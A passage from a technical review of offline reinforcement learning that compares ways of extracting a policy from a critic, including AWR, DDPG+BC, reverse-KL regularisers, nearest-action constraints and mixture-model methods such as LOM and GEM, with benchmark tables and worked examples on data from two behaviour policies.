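- Sampling, which takes the highest-valued of N actions from a cloned policy, as EMaQ does.

The study covered eight environments with two types of critic in each, making 16 settings. Within each setting, Park and colleagues varied the amounts of data for the critic and the actor separately and trained eight times on every combination, for 15,488 runs in total. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 settings. AWR was clearly better in the remaining one, a robot arm controlled from images. The table gives some of the average scores, including those for the robot arm.

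| Task and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL walker, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| ExORL cheetah, IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Antmaze with varying goals, contrastive critic | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Antmaze large, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| D4RL Walker2d, IQL | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| D4RL Hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm from images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The largest gains were on the ExORL tasks, where exploratory policies had collected varied but mostly poor data. This data trains the critic on many different actions, so its gradient is more likely to be reliable. The differences were much smaller on D4RL's Hopper and Walker2d.

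Park and colleagues offer three explanations for AWR's weaker results. One is that AWR only imitates, so its actions stay within the convex hull of the logged ones, while DDPG+BC can move towards actions with higher values. On ExORL walker, AWR's actions clustered near the centre of the range, and DDPG+BC's were more spread out. Averaging the logged actions would produce this pattern, but it could also mean that the best actions lie outside the hull.

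Another explanation is that AWR has a small effective sample size at low temperatures. On an antmaze dataset of 100,000 steps, AWR with λ = 1/3 overfitted severely, with low loss on the training data but high loss on held-out data. DDPG+BC avoids this problem because it doesn't weight the samples.

They also note that AWR's weights are always positive. If every state in the log is unique, a flexible enough network can reproduce each logged action, however small its weight, and the result would be the same as unweighted cloning. Making a good action more probable makes a poor one less probable only where the network has to treat neighbouring states alike.

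The study compares the overall effect of each method, so it doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Park and colleagues also didn't choose the environments to contain separate clusters of actions. They conclude that one should never choose AWR, but they tuned α, λ or N separately for every combination of data sizes. Someone with only a log would have to choose these settings without testing them in the environment, and a poor choice may be riskier with DDPG+BC because its actor can move to actions that the log doesn't cover.

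### Later work on extraction

More recent results support DDPG+BC in many cases, but not all. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) compared it with AWR on a medium-sized antmaze task in which the policy receives a goal as an extra input. *Beyond Success Rates* reports these average success rates:

| Critic | AWR | DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|
| IQL adapted to goals (GCIQL) | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Contrastive (CRL) | 0.67 | 0.87 |
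| QRL | 0.66 | 0.33 |

The QRL version of DDPG+BC also needs a learned model of the environment to calculate how actions affect value. Errors in that model could explain this version's poor result, but the comparison doesn't test this.

AWR remains useful when the critic can't provide a gradient with respect to the action. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, the algorithm learns only V(s,g), the value of state s for goal g. It estimates the advantage of a logged action as V(s',g) − V(s,g). According to the paper, this gives the action credit for the next state even when that state was due to chance.

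Some methods combine the two approaches. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first moves each logged action to a better one nearby, then trains the policy by weighted regression on these improved actions, so the policy can do better than the logged actions. But if the actions near −0.8 and +0.8 each improve within their own cluster, a regression with equal weights will still average the two clusters.

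Liu and Hofert (2024), in *Implicit and Explicit Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine maximising the critic's value with advantage-weighted cloning. They fit the policy with several functions because they expect mixed data to follow several distributions. On Maze2D, this made training steadier than a single weighting did.

Other recent work favours choosing among sampled actions. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes DDPG+BC and sampling from a flexible cloned policy as the two standard techniques, and uses one or the other depending on the environment. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the choice among samples depends only on how the critic ranks them. Doubling all the critic's values would leave the chosen action unchanged, whereas in AWR it would have the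 same effect as halving the temperature.

Sampling requires a model of the logged actions, however, so it brings back the problem that AWR and TD3+BC avoid.

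## Can the constraint be made to pick one cluster instead of the average?

TD3+BC pulls its actor towards the mean of the logged actions, which in the two-policy example lies in the gap between the clusters. A constraint that pulled towards one cluster would avoid this. The two main approaches researchers have tried are penalising the actor with the reverse KL divergence and comparing its action mainly with the closest logged actions.

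### What each direction of KL prefers

The table gives both divergences, in nats, between the logged actions of the two-policy example (equal weights) and three possible Gaussian actors.

| Actor | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, N(0, 0.65) | 1.4 | 11 |
| Narrow, on B's cluster, N(0.8, 0.01) | 63 | 0.69 |
| Narrow, in the gap, N(0, 0.01) | 31 | 26 |

Forward KL is much lower for a wide Gaussian than for a narrow one. If the actor has to be narrow, forward KL is lower in the gap between the clusters than on either one. Reverse KL is lower when the actor covers only B's cluster. Its value is then log 2, because the actor is twice as dense there as the data, and ignoring A's cluster adds nothing to it.

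Reverse KL is a distribution constraint, so it still depends on how common each cluster is. If A supplies 90% of the actions, a narrow actor has a divergence of 0.11 on A's cluster and 2.30 on B's. With a penalty weight of α, B's actions must be worth at least 2.2α more than A's before the best actor moves to B. The constraint can therefore keep the actor on a common but mediocre cluster.

### Why reverse KL needs a density

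Training can minimise the forward KL using logged actions alone. The reverse KL is

KL(π || β) = E[log π(a|s)] − E[log β(a|s)], with a drawn from the actor.

The second term needs a density for the actions the actor outputs, which usually comes from a fitted behaviour model. If that model is a single Gaussian, it would pull the actor into the gap between clusters. BRAC's sample-based version avoids fitting a behaviour model, but *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* found it more sensitive to its settings, possibly because this version trains two networks with opposing objectives.

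A behaviour model's variance can also be too small. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested a behaviour model whose mean action achieved 60% of optimal performance, changing only the variance. As the variance approached zero, the penalty and its gradients exploded and training became unstable. For a Gaussian, the slope of log β at a distance d from the mean has magnitude d/σ². At a distance of 0.5, that is 50 for σ = 0.1 and 5,000 for σ = 0.01. A model that fits narrow clusters will therefore produce very large gradients between them.

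### The entropy term

The term E[log π(a|s)] in the reverse KL is the negative of the actor's entropy, so minimising the divergence also rewards randomness. Cai and colleagues argue that this makes BRAC's actor too exploratory for offline use.

How much harm the entropy term does depends on the behaviour model. With the exact density of the two-policy example, the best Gaussian on B's cluster has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as B's own. With the fitted model N(0, 0.65), the best actor has a standard deviation of 0.81. Fixing the actor's standard deviation makes the entropy constant, so the term no longer affects training.

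### The nearest cluster or the best one

Reverse KL has a separate minimum at each cluster, and an actor trained by gradient steps usually goes to the one closest to where it starts. Suppose a deterministic actor follows the slope of the exact log β, ignoring the critic. If A and B supply equal shares of the actions, the actor moves to whichever cluster is on its side of 0. If A supplies 90% of the actions, the dividing line moves only to 0.014, so an actor starting at 0.1 still goes to B.

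If the actor starts on the worse cluster, the critic may be too weak to move it to the better one. Suppose the actor is on A's cluster and the critic's value rises linearly from A's cluster to B's. Any rise makes B's cluster the better choice, but the actor will cross the gap only if the total rise exceeds about 121α, because log β falls steeply on the way.

*Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (Chan, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compares forward and reverse KL for actors trained to match a distribution that gives high-valued actions more probability. One of its test problems has two reward peaks, one of height 1 at −0.5 and one of height 1.5 at +0.5. In the paper's small continuous-action problems, reverse KL could converge faster but sometimes stopped at a worse local solution. The best solution under forward KL could be worse than the best under reverse KL, particularly when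 the objective rewarded entropy strongly. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) also describes reverse KL as harder to optimise, but uses it for a Gaussian actor because it is mode-seeking.

Chan and colleagues found little difference between the two directions on standard benchmarks, and they suspect that the action values in those benchmarks mostly have one peak. BRAC likewise found that none of the four divergences it compared was consistently best. It conjectures that data from several policies vary more in the states they cover than in the actions at any one state.

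### How TD3+RKL tries to avoid the density

Cai and colleagues designed TD3+RKL for mixed datasets. It replaces the cloning term in TD3+BC with a regulariser that they derive from the reverse KL in four steps:

1. The actor is a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ. Its entropy is constant, which leaves the task of maximising the average of log β over the actor's actions.
2. A simple formula stands in for β. It gives probability e^(N−M) to each action logged at the state and e^(−M) to every other action, where M > N > 0 and M is large. The objective becomes N times the actor's probability of taking a logged action, minus M times its total probability over all actions.
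3. A single coefficient α replaces M and N, and the Gaussian density replaces the probabilities. Each action then contributes a term exp(−(μ(s) − a)²/2σ²), positive for logged actions and negative for the sum over all actions.
4. The exponential is dropped, which leaves squared distances. In place of the sum over all actions, the algorithm uses "negative samples", each the midpoint of two actions a₁ and a₂ drawn at random from the dataset.

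The actor then minimises

E[(μ(s) − a)² − α(μ(s) − (a₁ + a₂)/2)²]

alongside the usual term for the critic's value. The first part attracts it to logged actions, and the second is meant to repel it from the space between clusters. Cai and colleagues set α = 1 and multiply the regulariser by the variance-based weight λ(s) described earlier.

### Does the final loss still seek a mode?

The following calculation uses the formula as printed in the paper and may not describe the released code.

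Step 2 of the derivation has a problem. A policy's total probability over all actions is always 1, so the term multiplied by M is a constant and can't push the actor away from any action. The derivation therefore gives no reason to add negative samples.

Up to step 3, the attracting part favours a cluster over the average. With σ = 0.1, the average exponential in the two-policy example is 0.35 at +0.8 and less than one ten-millionth at 0. Cai and colleagues justify dropping the exponential by noting that it is monotonically increasing. That would leave the best action unchanged if there were only one term, but here several terms are summed. Dropping the exponential means that distant actions, which had almost no influence, now pull hardest, as in ordinary squared error.

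Let m(s) be the mean logged action at the state and m̄ the mean over the whole dataset. Expanding the squares gives

(1 − α)μ(s)² − 2μ(s)[m(s) − αm̄] + terms that don't contain μ(s).

The logged actions affect the actor only through the two means. Two clusters at −0.8 and +0.8 have the same effect as a single cluster at 0, so minimising the loss cannot locate either of the two.

At the paper's setting, α = 1, the squared term disappears and the loss is linear in μ(s). The loss then pushes the actor in the direction of m(s) − m̄ until the critic or the limit of the action range stops it. If the state's mean m(s) equals the dataset's mean m̄, the loss doesn't push the actor at all. This would happen at every state if the whole log looked like the two-policy example, where the loss would be about 0.33 for any action.

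Other values of α don't restore the property. Below 1, the loss has a single minimum at [m(s) − αm̄]/(1 − α). Above 1, it pushes the actor away from that point towards the limits of the range, regardless of where the clusters are. Drawing a₁ and a₂ from the same state, as the paper's illustration seems to suggest, would simplify the loss to (1 − α)(μ(s) − m(s))² plus a constant, so it would have no effect at α = 1.

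The printed loss might still help with some mixed data for a different reason. Suppose half the actions at a state come from an expert that acts at 0.6, and half from a random policy with a mean of 0. Squared error pulls the actor to the average, 0.3. With α = 0.5 and a dataset mean of 0, the printed loss has its minimum at 0.6, which is the expert's action. At α = 1, the loss pushes the actor beyond 0.6, and the critic has to limit how far the actor moves.

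### TD3+RKL's results

To create mixed data, Cai and colleagues combined D4RL's random datasets with three others. They compared TD3+RKL with behaviour cloning, BRAC, TD3+BC and CDC, which uses forward KL.

| Data added to random data | Cloning | BRAC | CDC | TD3+BC | TD3+RKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 24.2 | 36.0 | 28.9 | 33.6 | 40.9 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 11.4 | 8.2 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 28.3 |
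| Walker2d medium-replay | 3.3 | 0.6 | 13.7 | 5.8 | 16.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 43.9 | 37.7 | 34.2 | 84.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 41.2 | 6.2 | 34.4 | 103.2 | 106.5 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 5.6 | 1.0 | 7.9 | 5.4 | 24.9 |
| HalfCheetah expert | 47.3 | 16.9 | 38.5 | 89.8 | 107.5 |
| Hopper expert | 69.6 | 9.4 | 88.4 | 99.7 | 111.8 |
| Walker2d expert | 11.3 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 20.7 |
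| Average | 28.6 | 12.9 | 31.2 | 49.4 | 62.0 |

TD3+RKL had the highest score on all nine. Its advantage over TD3+BC was much smaller on twelve standard D4RL datasets, where it averaged 66.2 against 62.9. Those twelve include medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, which already mix data from several policies. TD3+BC scored slightly higher on both of these for Walker2d.

On Walker2d, adding random data to the expert data cut TD3+RKL's score from 106.9 to 20.7 and TD3+BC's from 105.7 to 3.5. The expert's actions were still in the dataset, so both methods failed to use them. Cai and colleagues conclude that the regulariser should also account for how good each behaviour policy was.

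These mixtures differ from the two-policy example. A random policy may spread its actions widely, so the log can contain an expert cluster on a broad background, with no empty gap. It may also fall over early, so most later states come from the expert. The scores show that TD3+RKL handles added random data better, but not that it picks one of two clusters.

The paper's ablation doesn't settle the question either. Cai and colleagues removed the critic's term and trained actors only to imitate D4RL's expert data, using the regularisers from TD3+RKL, TD3+BC, CDC and BRAC. TD3+RKL's regulariser did better than TD3+BC's squared error on Walker2d and about as well on the other two robots. Both did much better than the KL penalties from CDC and BRAC, but they were used with deterministic actors and the KL penalties with stochastic ones.

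Each expert dataset comes from a single expert policy, so this experiment doesn't test conflicting clusters. It also changes the regulariser and the weight λ(s) together. A more informative test would train on mixed data with the critic included and compare plain squared error, squared error with λ(s), and the new regulariser without λ(s).

The imitation result is also hard to reconcile with the printed loss. Without a critic, that loss at α = 1 would push almost every action component to one of its limits. This could imitate an expert whose actions are mostly near the limits, but the code may also compute something other than the printed loss.

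### Keeping the reverse KL intact

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior*, keep the density in the objective. Their method, SRPO, also fixes the actor's variance to remove the entropy term. The actor then follows

slope of Q(s,a) + α × slope of log β(a|s),

evaluated at its own action. This requires only the slope of the log-density, which SRPO takes from a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from logged actions. Unlike a single Gaussian, such a model can represent separate clusters.

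In a test with two-dimensional actions, a Gaussian actor trained with forward KL produced actions between the clusters, while one trained with reverse KL produced actions in a single cluster. On D4RL, SRPO averaged 87.1 over nine locomotion datasets, compared with 76.9 for IQL, and 73.6 over six antmaze datasets, compared with 63.0 for IQL.

The comparison with IDQL is more informative because IDQL has nearly the same critic and behaviour model as SRPO. IDQL acts by sampling several actions from the behaviour model and choosing among them. It averaged 82.1 on locomotion and 79.1 on antmaze, so reducing the policy to one action per state did not hurt performance on locomotion but may have hurt it on antmaze.

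SRPO also averages the slope over several levels of added noise, which may make training smoother but changes the objective. In the two-policy example, noise with a standard deviation above about 0.8 merges the two clusters into a single peak at 0, so the higher noise levels again pull the policy towards the middle.

### Following the nearest logged action

Another way to choose a cluster is to measure the actor's distance from the nearest logged action. Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called PRDC. It measures the distance from the actor's choice to the nearest state-action pair in the whole log:

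d(s,a) = minimum over logged pairs (ŝ, â) of ‖(b·s, a) − (b·ŝ, â)‖.

The constant b sets the weight given to differences in state. At each update, PRDC searches the log for the nearest pair and pulls the actor towards that pair's action. The rest of the algorithm follows TD3+BC. A tree index speeds up the search enough for PRDC to run faster than CQL on Hopper's medium dataset.

Taking the minimum keeps distant clusters from influencing the actor, but this depends on b. Suppose the log contains −0.8 at the current state and +0.8 at a neighbouring state, and the actor outputs 0.1. PRDC pulls the actor towards the neighbour's action only if b times the distance between the states is below about 0.57. If b is too large, the nearest match is always the state's own logged action, so PRDC becomes ordinary cloning and again pulls the actor towards the average. If b is too small, the actor can copy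 actions that suited very different states. On Hopper's medium dataset, PRDC did well with b at 1, 2 or 5 and poorly at 0.1 and 1,000.

Ran and colleagues tested the idea on a line of 102 cells with a reward only at the right-hand end. Every logged action was −1 (left) or +1 (right). They counted a method as successful only if it reached the goal in all 50 test episodes.

- With equal numbers of left and right actions, BEAR output actions close to 0 and failed. TD3+BC succeeded, so its critic was able to overcome the pull towards the average.
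- With 99 left actions for every right action, TD3+BC always went left and failed.
- In the hardest dataset, right actions were equally rare in the odd-numbered cells and never occurred in the even-numbered ones. PRDC still succeeded, by copying right actions from neighbouring cells.

PRDC succeeds in the last case only because moving right is the best action everywhere. In a maze, a good action in one cell might hit a wall in the next.

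The paper also bounds the difference between the critic's value for the actor's action and its value for any action the behaviour policy supports. The difference is at most [(K + 2)/b + 1]Lε, where ε is the largest distance d, and K and L limit how quickly the behaviour policy and the critic can change. The bound can't hold in general for mixed data, because it in effect assumes one kind of action per state. If the actor always copied B's logged actions exactly, ε would be 0, and the bound would require A's and B's actions to have equal values.

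### Weighting the nearby actions

Following a single neighbour makes PRDC vulnerable to bad data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, point out that a corrupted or poor action near the actor can mislead it, and that searching the whole dataset is expensive. Their method, Adaptive Weighted Constraint (AWC), uses several nearby actions:

1. It gives each logged action the weight 1/(‖π(s) − a‖² + ε), where π(s) is the actor's current action and ε is a small constant.
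2. It divides these weights by their total at the state and discards actions whose share is below a threshold.
3. It trains a separate network to output the weighted geometric median of the remaining actions, the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to them.
4. It trains the actor to maximise the critic's value while staying close to that network's output.

Using a weighted median instead of a weighted mean matters when two clusters remain. Suppose A and B are equally common and the actor is at 0.1, so B's actions have 62% of the total weight. The weighted mean would be at 0.20, in the gap between the clusters, but the weighted median is in B's cluster. Ran and colleagues had tried averaging the actions of the two or four nearest neighbours in PRDC, which did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

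AWC's choice depends more on how common each cluster is. The table leaves out the critic and shows how far right the actor must be before each constraint pulls it towards B. In the last two rows, each cluster is a single point, all actions are available at the same state, and AWC's filter is off.

| Constraint | A supplies 50% | A supplies 90% | A supplies 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL with the exact density | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
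| Nearest logged action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AWC | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

If B is a rare expert, the critic has to move an AWC actor most of the way to B's cluster before the constraint starts to help. AWC is therefore less sensitive to a few bad actions across the gap, but also less able to exploit a few good ones.

A geometric median resists outliers, but AWC's weights are largest for actions close to the actor. If ε is 0.001, a bad action at the actor's position has about 2,500 times the weight of an action 1.6 away in the other cluster. The weights don't use rewards or advantages, so only the critic can distinguish a good cluster from a bad one. An actor that starts near poor actions gives them more weight, which keeps it near them.

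As printed, the formulas divide each action's weight by the total weight at its state. Most states in a continuous log have only one action, so the result is 1 and the weighting has no effect. The network would then learn an ordinary median over similar states, which could still fall in the gap between clusters. The code may normalise over a batch of different states, but the three-page paper doesn't describe this.

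Chen, Liu and colleagues report that their method had the best average score on five of nine D4RL datasets, compared with five other methods. The table compares AWC with PRDC and TD3+BC.

| Dataset | TD3+BC | PRDC | AWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 48.3 | 63.5 | 57.1 |
| Hopper medium | 59.3 | 100.3 | 89.9 |
| Walker2d medium | 83.7 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 44.6 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
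| Hopper medium-replay | 60.9 | 100.1 | 102.1 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 81.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 90.7 | 94.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 98.0 | 109.2 | 111.9 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 110.1 | 111.2 | 112.8 |

AWC beats PRDC on five of the six mixed datasets and on only one of the three medium datasets, as one would expect if AWC handles conflicting actions better. But both methods improve greatly on TD3+BC for Hopper's medium data, which come from a single policy. Much of their advantage over TD3+BC may therefore come from a looser or better-tuned constraint.

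### Searching around every logged action

An actor that follows nearby data can miss a better cluster elsewhere. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* avoids this in its critic. An extra network finds the best action within a small radius of each logged action, and an expectile loss like IQL's moves the value estimate towards the highest value among these actions. The critic can therefore find a good cluster wherever the actor starts.

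The radius is proportional to exp(−cA(s,a)), where c is a positive constant, so the search is wider around poor actions. This lets the algorithm look for better actions where the data are bad, but it could also let the search into the gap between the clusters. In the two-policy example, a base radius of 0.1 around an action at −0.8 would reach the middle if cA were below about −2.1. The actual algorithm uses a penalty instead of a fixed limit, so a sufficiently optimistic critic could push the action beyond the radius.

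In tests on mixtures of random and expert data, the method generally did better than CQL, IQL and SPOT, which models the behaviour policy's support. The advantage grew as the share of expert data fell, and the adaptive radius did better than a uniform one. However, the method's final regression step can still average two good clusters.

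## Does a mixture or latent-variable model of the behaviour solve the problem?

An algorithm can model the clusters explicitly and use the critic to choose between them, rather than rely on a constraint to settle on a good one. A mixture model represents the clusters with several Gaussians. A latent-variable model turns a hidden code into an action, so different codes can produce actions in different clusters.

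### Mixture density networks

A mixture density network takes a state as input and outputs the parameters of M Gaussian components. Component i has a mean μᵢ(s), a standard deviation σᵢ(s) and a weight αᵢ(s), and the weights add up to 1. The density of an action is

β̂(a|s) = Σᵢ αᵢ(s) N(a; μᵢ(s), σᵢ²(s)).

Training maximises the average log of this density over the logged actions, as it does for a single Gaussian. In the two-policy example, two components can match the data exactly, which lowers the average negative log-likelihood from 1.20 to −0.19 nats.

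The mixture avoids averaging because each logged action mostly affects the component closest to it. The update to a component's mean is proportional to rᵢ(a − μᵢ)/σᵢ², where

rᵢ = αᵢ N(a; μᵢ, σᵢ²) / β̂(a|s)

is the probability, under the current model, that component i produced the action. This probability is called the component's responsibility. Once one component is close to B's cluster, B's actions hardly move the other. But if both components start with identical parameters, they receive identical updates and settle together on the overall mean, so training relies on random starting values to separate them.

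If a mixture has too few components, some have to cover more than one cluster. For example, if the actions form four clusters at the corners of a square, two components will each cover a pair of corners, with their means in the gaps between clusters. If it has too many, a component can fit just a few actions and become very narrow. The likelihood can increase without limit as a component centred on one logged action narrows, because its density at that action keeps rising.

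### Choosing a component and imitating it

Wang and colleagues built Learning on One Mode (LOM) on the idea that a policy needs only the best cluster at each state. The method works in four steps:

1. It fits a mixture density network to the log and then keeps it fixed.
2. It trains a critic on the behaviour policy, using the logged next action in the target r + γQ(s', a').
3. It values each component by the average of Q(s,a) over actions sampled from that component, and selects the highest.
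4. It samples actions from the selected component and trains a Gaussian actor to imitate them, with weights that grow exponentially with their advantage over the component's mean action.

The last step resembles AWR, but the actor imitates samples from one component instead of the logged actions, so the other clusters can't pull it towards the average. As with IQL, errors in the values of unlogged actions can make the actor's policy worse but don't enter the critic's targets.

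Wang and colleagues prove that choosing the best component is at least as good as the behaviour policy in every state, because the behaviour policy's value is a weighted average of its components' values. If A's component has weight 0.9 and value 4, and B's has weight 0.1 and value 10, the behaviour policy has value 4.6 and choosing B has value 10. They also prove that imitating the chosen component with advantage weights can only improve the policy further.

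Both theorems treat the fitted mixture as the true behaviour policy and assume exact values. They therefore guarantee an improvement only on the fitted model, which may be much worse than the policies that produced the log. With a single component, the model in the two-policy example would be N(0, 0.65), which mostly steers into the gap, so a policy that improves on it could still be poor. The second theorem also assumes that the actor reproduces the ideal weighted policy exactly, which a Gaussian usually can't.

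Averaging could also return in the final step. If A's and B's clusters are about equally good, small errors in the critic determine which one LOM selects, and the selection may switch between neighbouring states. A Gaussian actor that outputs similar distributions for those states would then imitate both clusters.

### The four-goal robot tests

To test the method on data with clearly separate clusters, Wang and colleagues designed three tasks for a simulated robot arm. In FetchReach, the arm must reach one of four positions arranged symmetrically around it. One position gives a reward of 2, the other three give 1, and anywhere else gives 0. In FetchPush and FetchPickAndPlace, the arm must move a cube to one of four positions, with the same rewards.

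An expert policy collected 4 million transitions for each task. From each starting state, the dataset contains one trajectory to each of the four goals, so the logged actions point in four conflicting directions. The table gives the average scores.

| Method | FetchReach | FetchPush | FetchPickAndPlace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with a single Gaussian | 14.3 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| Cloning with a mixture | 17.1 | 18.9 | 8.1 |
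| AWAC | 32.4 | 26.8 | 22.7 |
| Advantage-weighted GAN | 42.3 | 41.2 | 29.2 |
| Advantage-weighted VAE | 40.8 | 41.8 | 30.5 |
| LOM | 47.2 | 44.3 | 34.2 |

On FetchReach, the mixture reproduced all four clusters but scored only 2.8 points more than the Gaussian that averaged them. AWAC's Gaussian also produced actions outside the data, yet AWAC scored nearly twice as much as the mixture because it gives more weight to the better goal. On this task, choosing among the clusters therefore mattered more than representing them all.

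Not knowing which goal is best can't fully explain the mixture's low scores. A policy that picked a goal at random and went straight there would earn an average reward of 1.25, about 63% of the maximum of 2. The mixture earned between 24% and 43% of LOM's score. One possible reason is that the mixture draws a new component at every step, so the arm keeps changing direction near the start.

LOM scored about 54% more than AWAC on average, but only about 10% more than the better of the two advantage-weighted generative models on each task. Any model can therefore get most of the gain over AWAC by representing several clusters and giving more weight to the good ones.

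### How many components?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of components on FetchReach, where the correct number is four. With too few components, the selected component was wide, and LOM imitated actions that were not in the data. With too many, the selected component shrank almost to a point.

On D4RL's locomotion tasks, scores on the medium-replay datasets kept improving as the number of mixture components rose from 1 to 5, 10, 15 and 20. Scores on the full-replay datasets, which contain everything an expert saw during its training, stopped improving at 10. The medium-replay result doesn't mean that those data contain 20 clusters, because choosing the best of 20 narrow components is similar to choosing the best of 20 candidate actions, which could help even if the data have only one peak.

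The full D4RL results support this reading. LOM scored best or tied for best on 12 of 15 datasets, but its largest lead was on Hopper's medium data, which come from a single policy. It scored 100.8 there, compared with 89.0 for the next best method. On Hopper's medium-expert data, it led by only 0.1.

### Closed-form improvement

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, avoid training an actor altogether. They reason that if the policy must stay close to the logged behaviour, the critic is roughly linear over the actions it can choose. The best permitted action then has a formula. For a fitted Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, it is

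μ + √(2 log τ) × Σg / √(gᵀΣg),

where g is the gradient of Q at the mean and τ sets how far the action may move. With one-dimensional actions and the usual setting, log τ = 0.5, the policy moves exactly one standard deviation in the direction in which the critic's value rises.

In the two-policy example with equal weights, the fitted Gaussian's standard deviation is 0.81, so this step happens to go from 0 almost exactly to one of the clusters. Its direction depends on the critic's gradient in the gap between the clusters, where there is no data. If A supplies 90% of the actions, a step from the mean towards B ends at −0.15 and misses B's cluster. If six joint torques should all rise equally, the step moves each one by only 0.33.

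For a mixture, the permitted region can consist of several separate pieces, so there is no simple formula. Li and colleagues use two approximations and keep whichever resulting action has the higher critic value. The first takes a step like the one above from the mean of each component and chooses among the results. The second replaces the log of the average density with the average of the log densities, which merges the components into one peak and is sensible when they overlap. In the two-policy example, the merged peak is in the gap, but no action satisfies the second approximation's constraint at log τ = 0.5, so a correct implementation has to use the first approximation.

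As printed, the first approximation also excludes weak components. A component is eligible only if its weight times its peak density is at least 1/τ of the largest such product. At log τ = 0.5 that fraction is 61%, so if A's and B's clusters are equally wide, B must supply at least 38% of the actions, which rules out a rare expert. The code may use a looser rule than the printed formula. At log τ = 0 the formula normally allows only one component, yet the score on Hopper's medium-expert data, 104.2, was identical to that of a simpler rule that considers every component with enough weight.

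This simpler rule takes the mean of whichever component the critic values most. The table compares it with cloning on the three medium-expert datasets.

| Medium-expert dataset | Cloning, single Gaussian | Cloning, mixture | Best component's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 46.6 | 51.7 | 91.3 |
| Hopper | 53.9 | 69.2 | 104.2 |
| Walker2d | 92.3 | 93.2 | 104.1 |

As in the four-goal tests, the mixture alone helped less than choosing among its components.

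Li and colleagues also tested the effect of the mixture while keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. The totals are over nine locomotion datasets.

| How the algorithm uses the behaviour model | Single Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several samples | 665.5 | 670.6 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 669.7 | 671.2 |
| Closed-form improvement | 688.9 | 725.8 |

The mixture made almost no difference to the first two methods. It added 37 points to closed-form improvement, but about a third of that came from the three medium datasets, each produced by a single policy. A mixture can fit a skewed or uneven cluster better than a single Gaussian, so part of the gain may not come from modelling separate clusters.

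The method also depends on an accurate critic gradient, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. On Hopper's medium-expert data, the mixture version scored 73.0 at log τ = 0.5 and 104.2 at log τ = 0, where it doesn't move away from the component means. The main reported total of 757.0 uses the higher score, from log τ = 0, for that one dataset.

### GEM: a mixture for the actor as well

*GEM* (guided expectation-maximisation; Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one mixture as the actor and a separate one as the behaviour model. To fit a mixture, standard expectation-maximisation alternately calculates each component's responsibility for each data point and refits the components with those responsibilities as weights. GEM makes gradient updates of the same form, but also weights each logged action by an exponential of its advantage.

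The formula for the responsibilities doesn't use the advantages, so the components can stay on their clusters while the weights shift towards the better components. In the earlier AWR example at a temperature of 1, the Gaussian's mean ended up in the gap. With the same advantages, the ideal GEM actor keeps its means at −0.8 and +0.8 and raises B's weight to 73%.

To act, GEM takes the mean of the actor's heaviest component and adds N samples from one of the two mixtures, usually 1,024. It scores each candidate as

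average Q − λ × standard deviation of Q + w × z(a).

The average and standard deviation are over an ensemble of critics, so the second term penalises actions whose value estimates vary across the critics. The last term measures support by standardising each candidate's log-density under the behaviour model, using the mean and standard deviation of the log-densities of all the candidates at that state.

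This scaling gives the weight w a similar meaning in every state, whether the logged actions are tightly clustered or widely spread. In the two-policy example, if one of 1,024 candidates fell in the middle of the gap, its z would be about −26, so it might not be selected even if the critics greatly overestimated its value.

However, the support term also penalises rare actions that are well within the data. If A supplies 90% of the candidates and B 10%, B's candidates have a z about 2.3 lower on average and need a higher value to make up the difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss high rewards when the actions that earn them are rare.

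GEM's average scores on locomotion and Maze2D rose with the number of candidates up to about 1,024 and then levelled off, whereas EMaQ tended to get worse on medium-expert data with many candidates. Because GEM scores the candidates in parallel, going from 1 to 2,048 raised the time per decision only from about 1.25 to 1.33 milliseconds, though memory use roughly quadrupled.

The table compares GEM's average scores with those of IQL, whose training method GEM largely follows, and two other algorithms. ReBRAC is a refined version of TD3+BC with a deterministic actor.

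| Tasks | AWAC | IQL | ReBRAC | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 79.4 | 81.6 | 89.7 | 89.7 |
| Antmaze | 18.6 | 57.2 | 78.4 | 66.3 |
| Maze2D | 121.9 | 46.2 | 96.8 | 88.9 |

GEM improved on IQL in all three groups of tasks, but the two methods differ in the actor, the number of candidates and the scoring rule, so the actor alone may not explain the gain. ReBRAC outputs only one action per state, yet it matched GEM on locomotion and did better in both kinds of maze. AWAC had the highest Maze2D average of the four. These results are hard to explain if the main obstacle is representing several clusters of actions.

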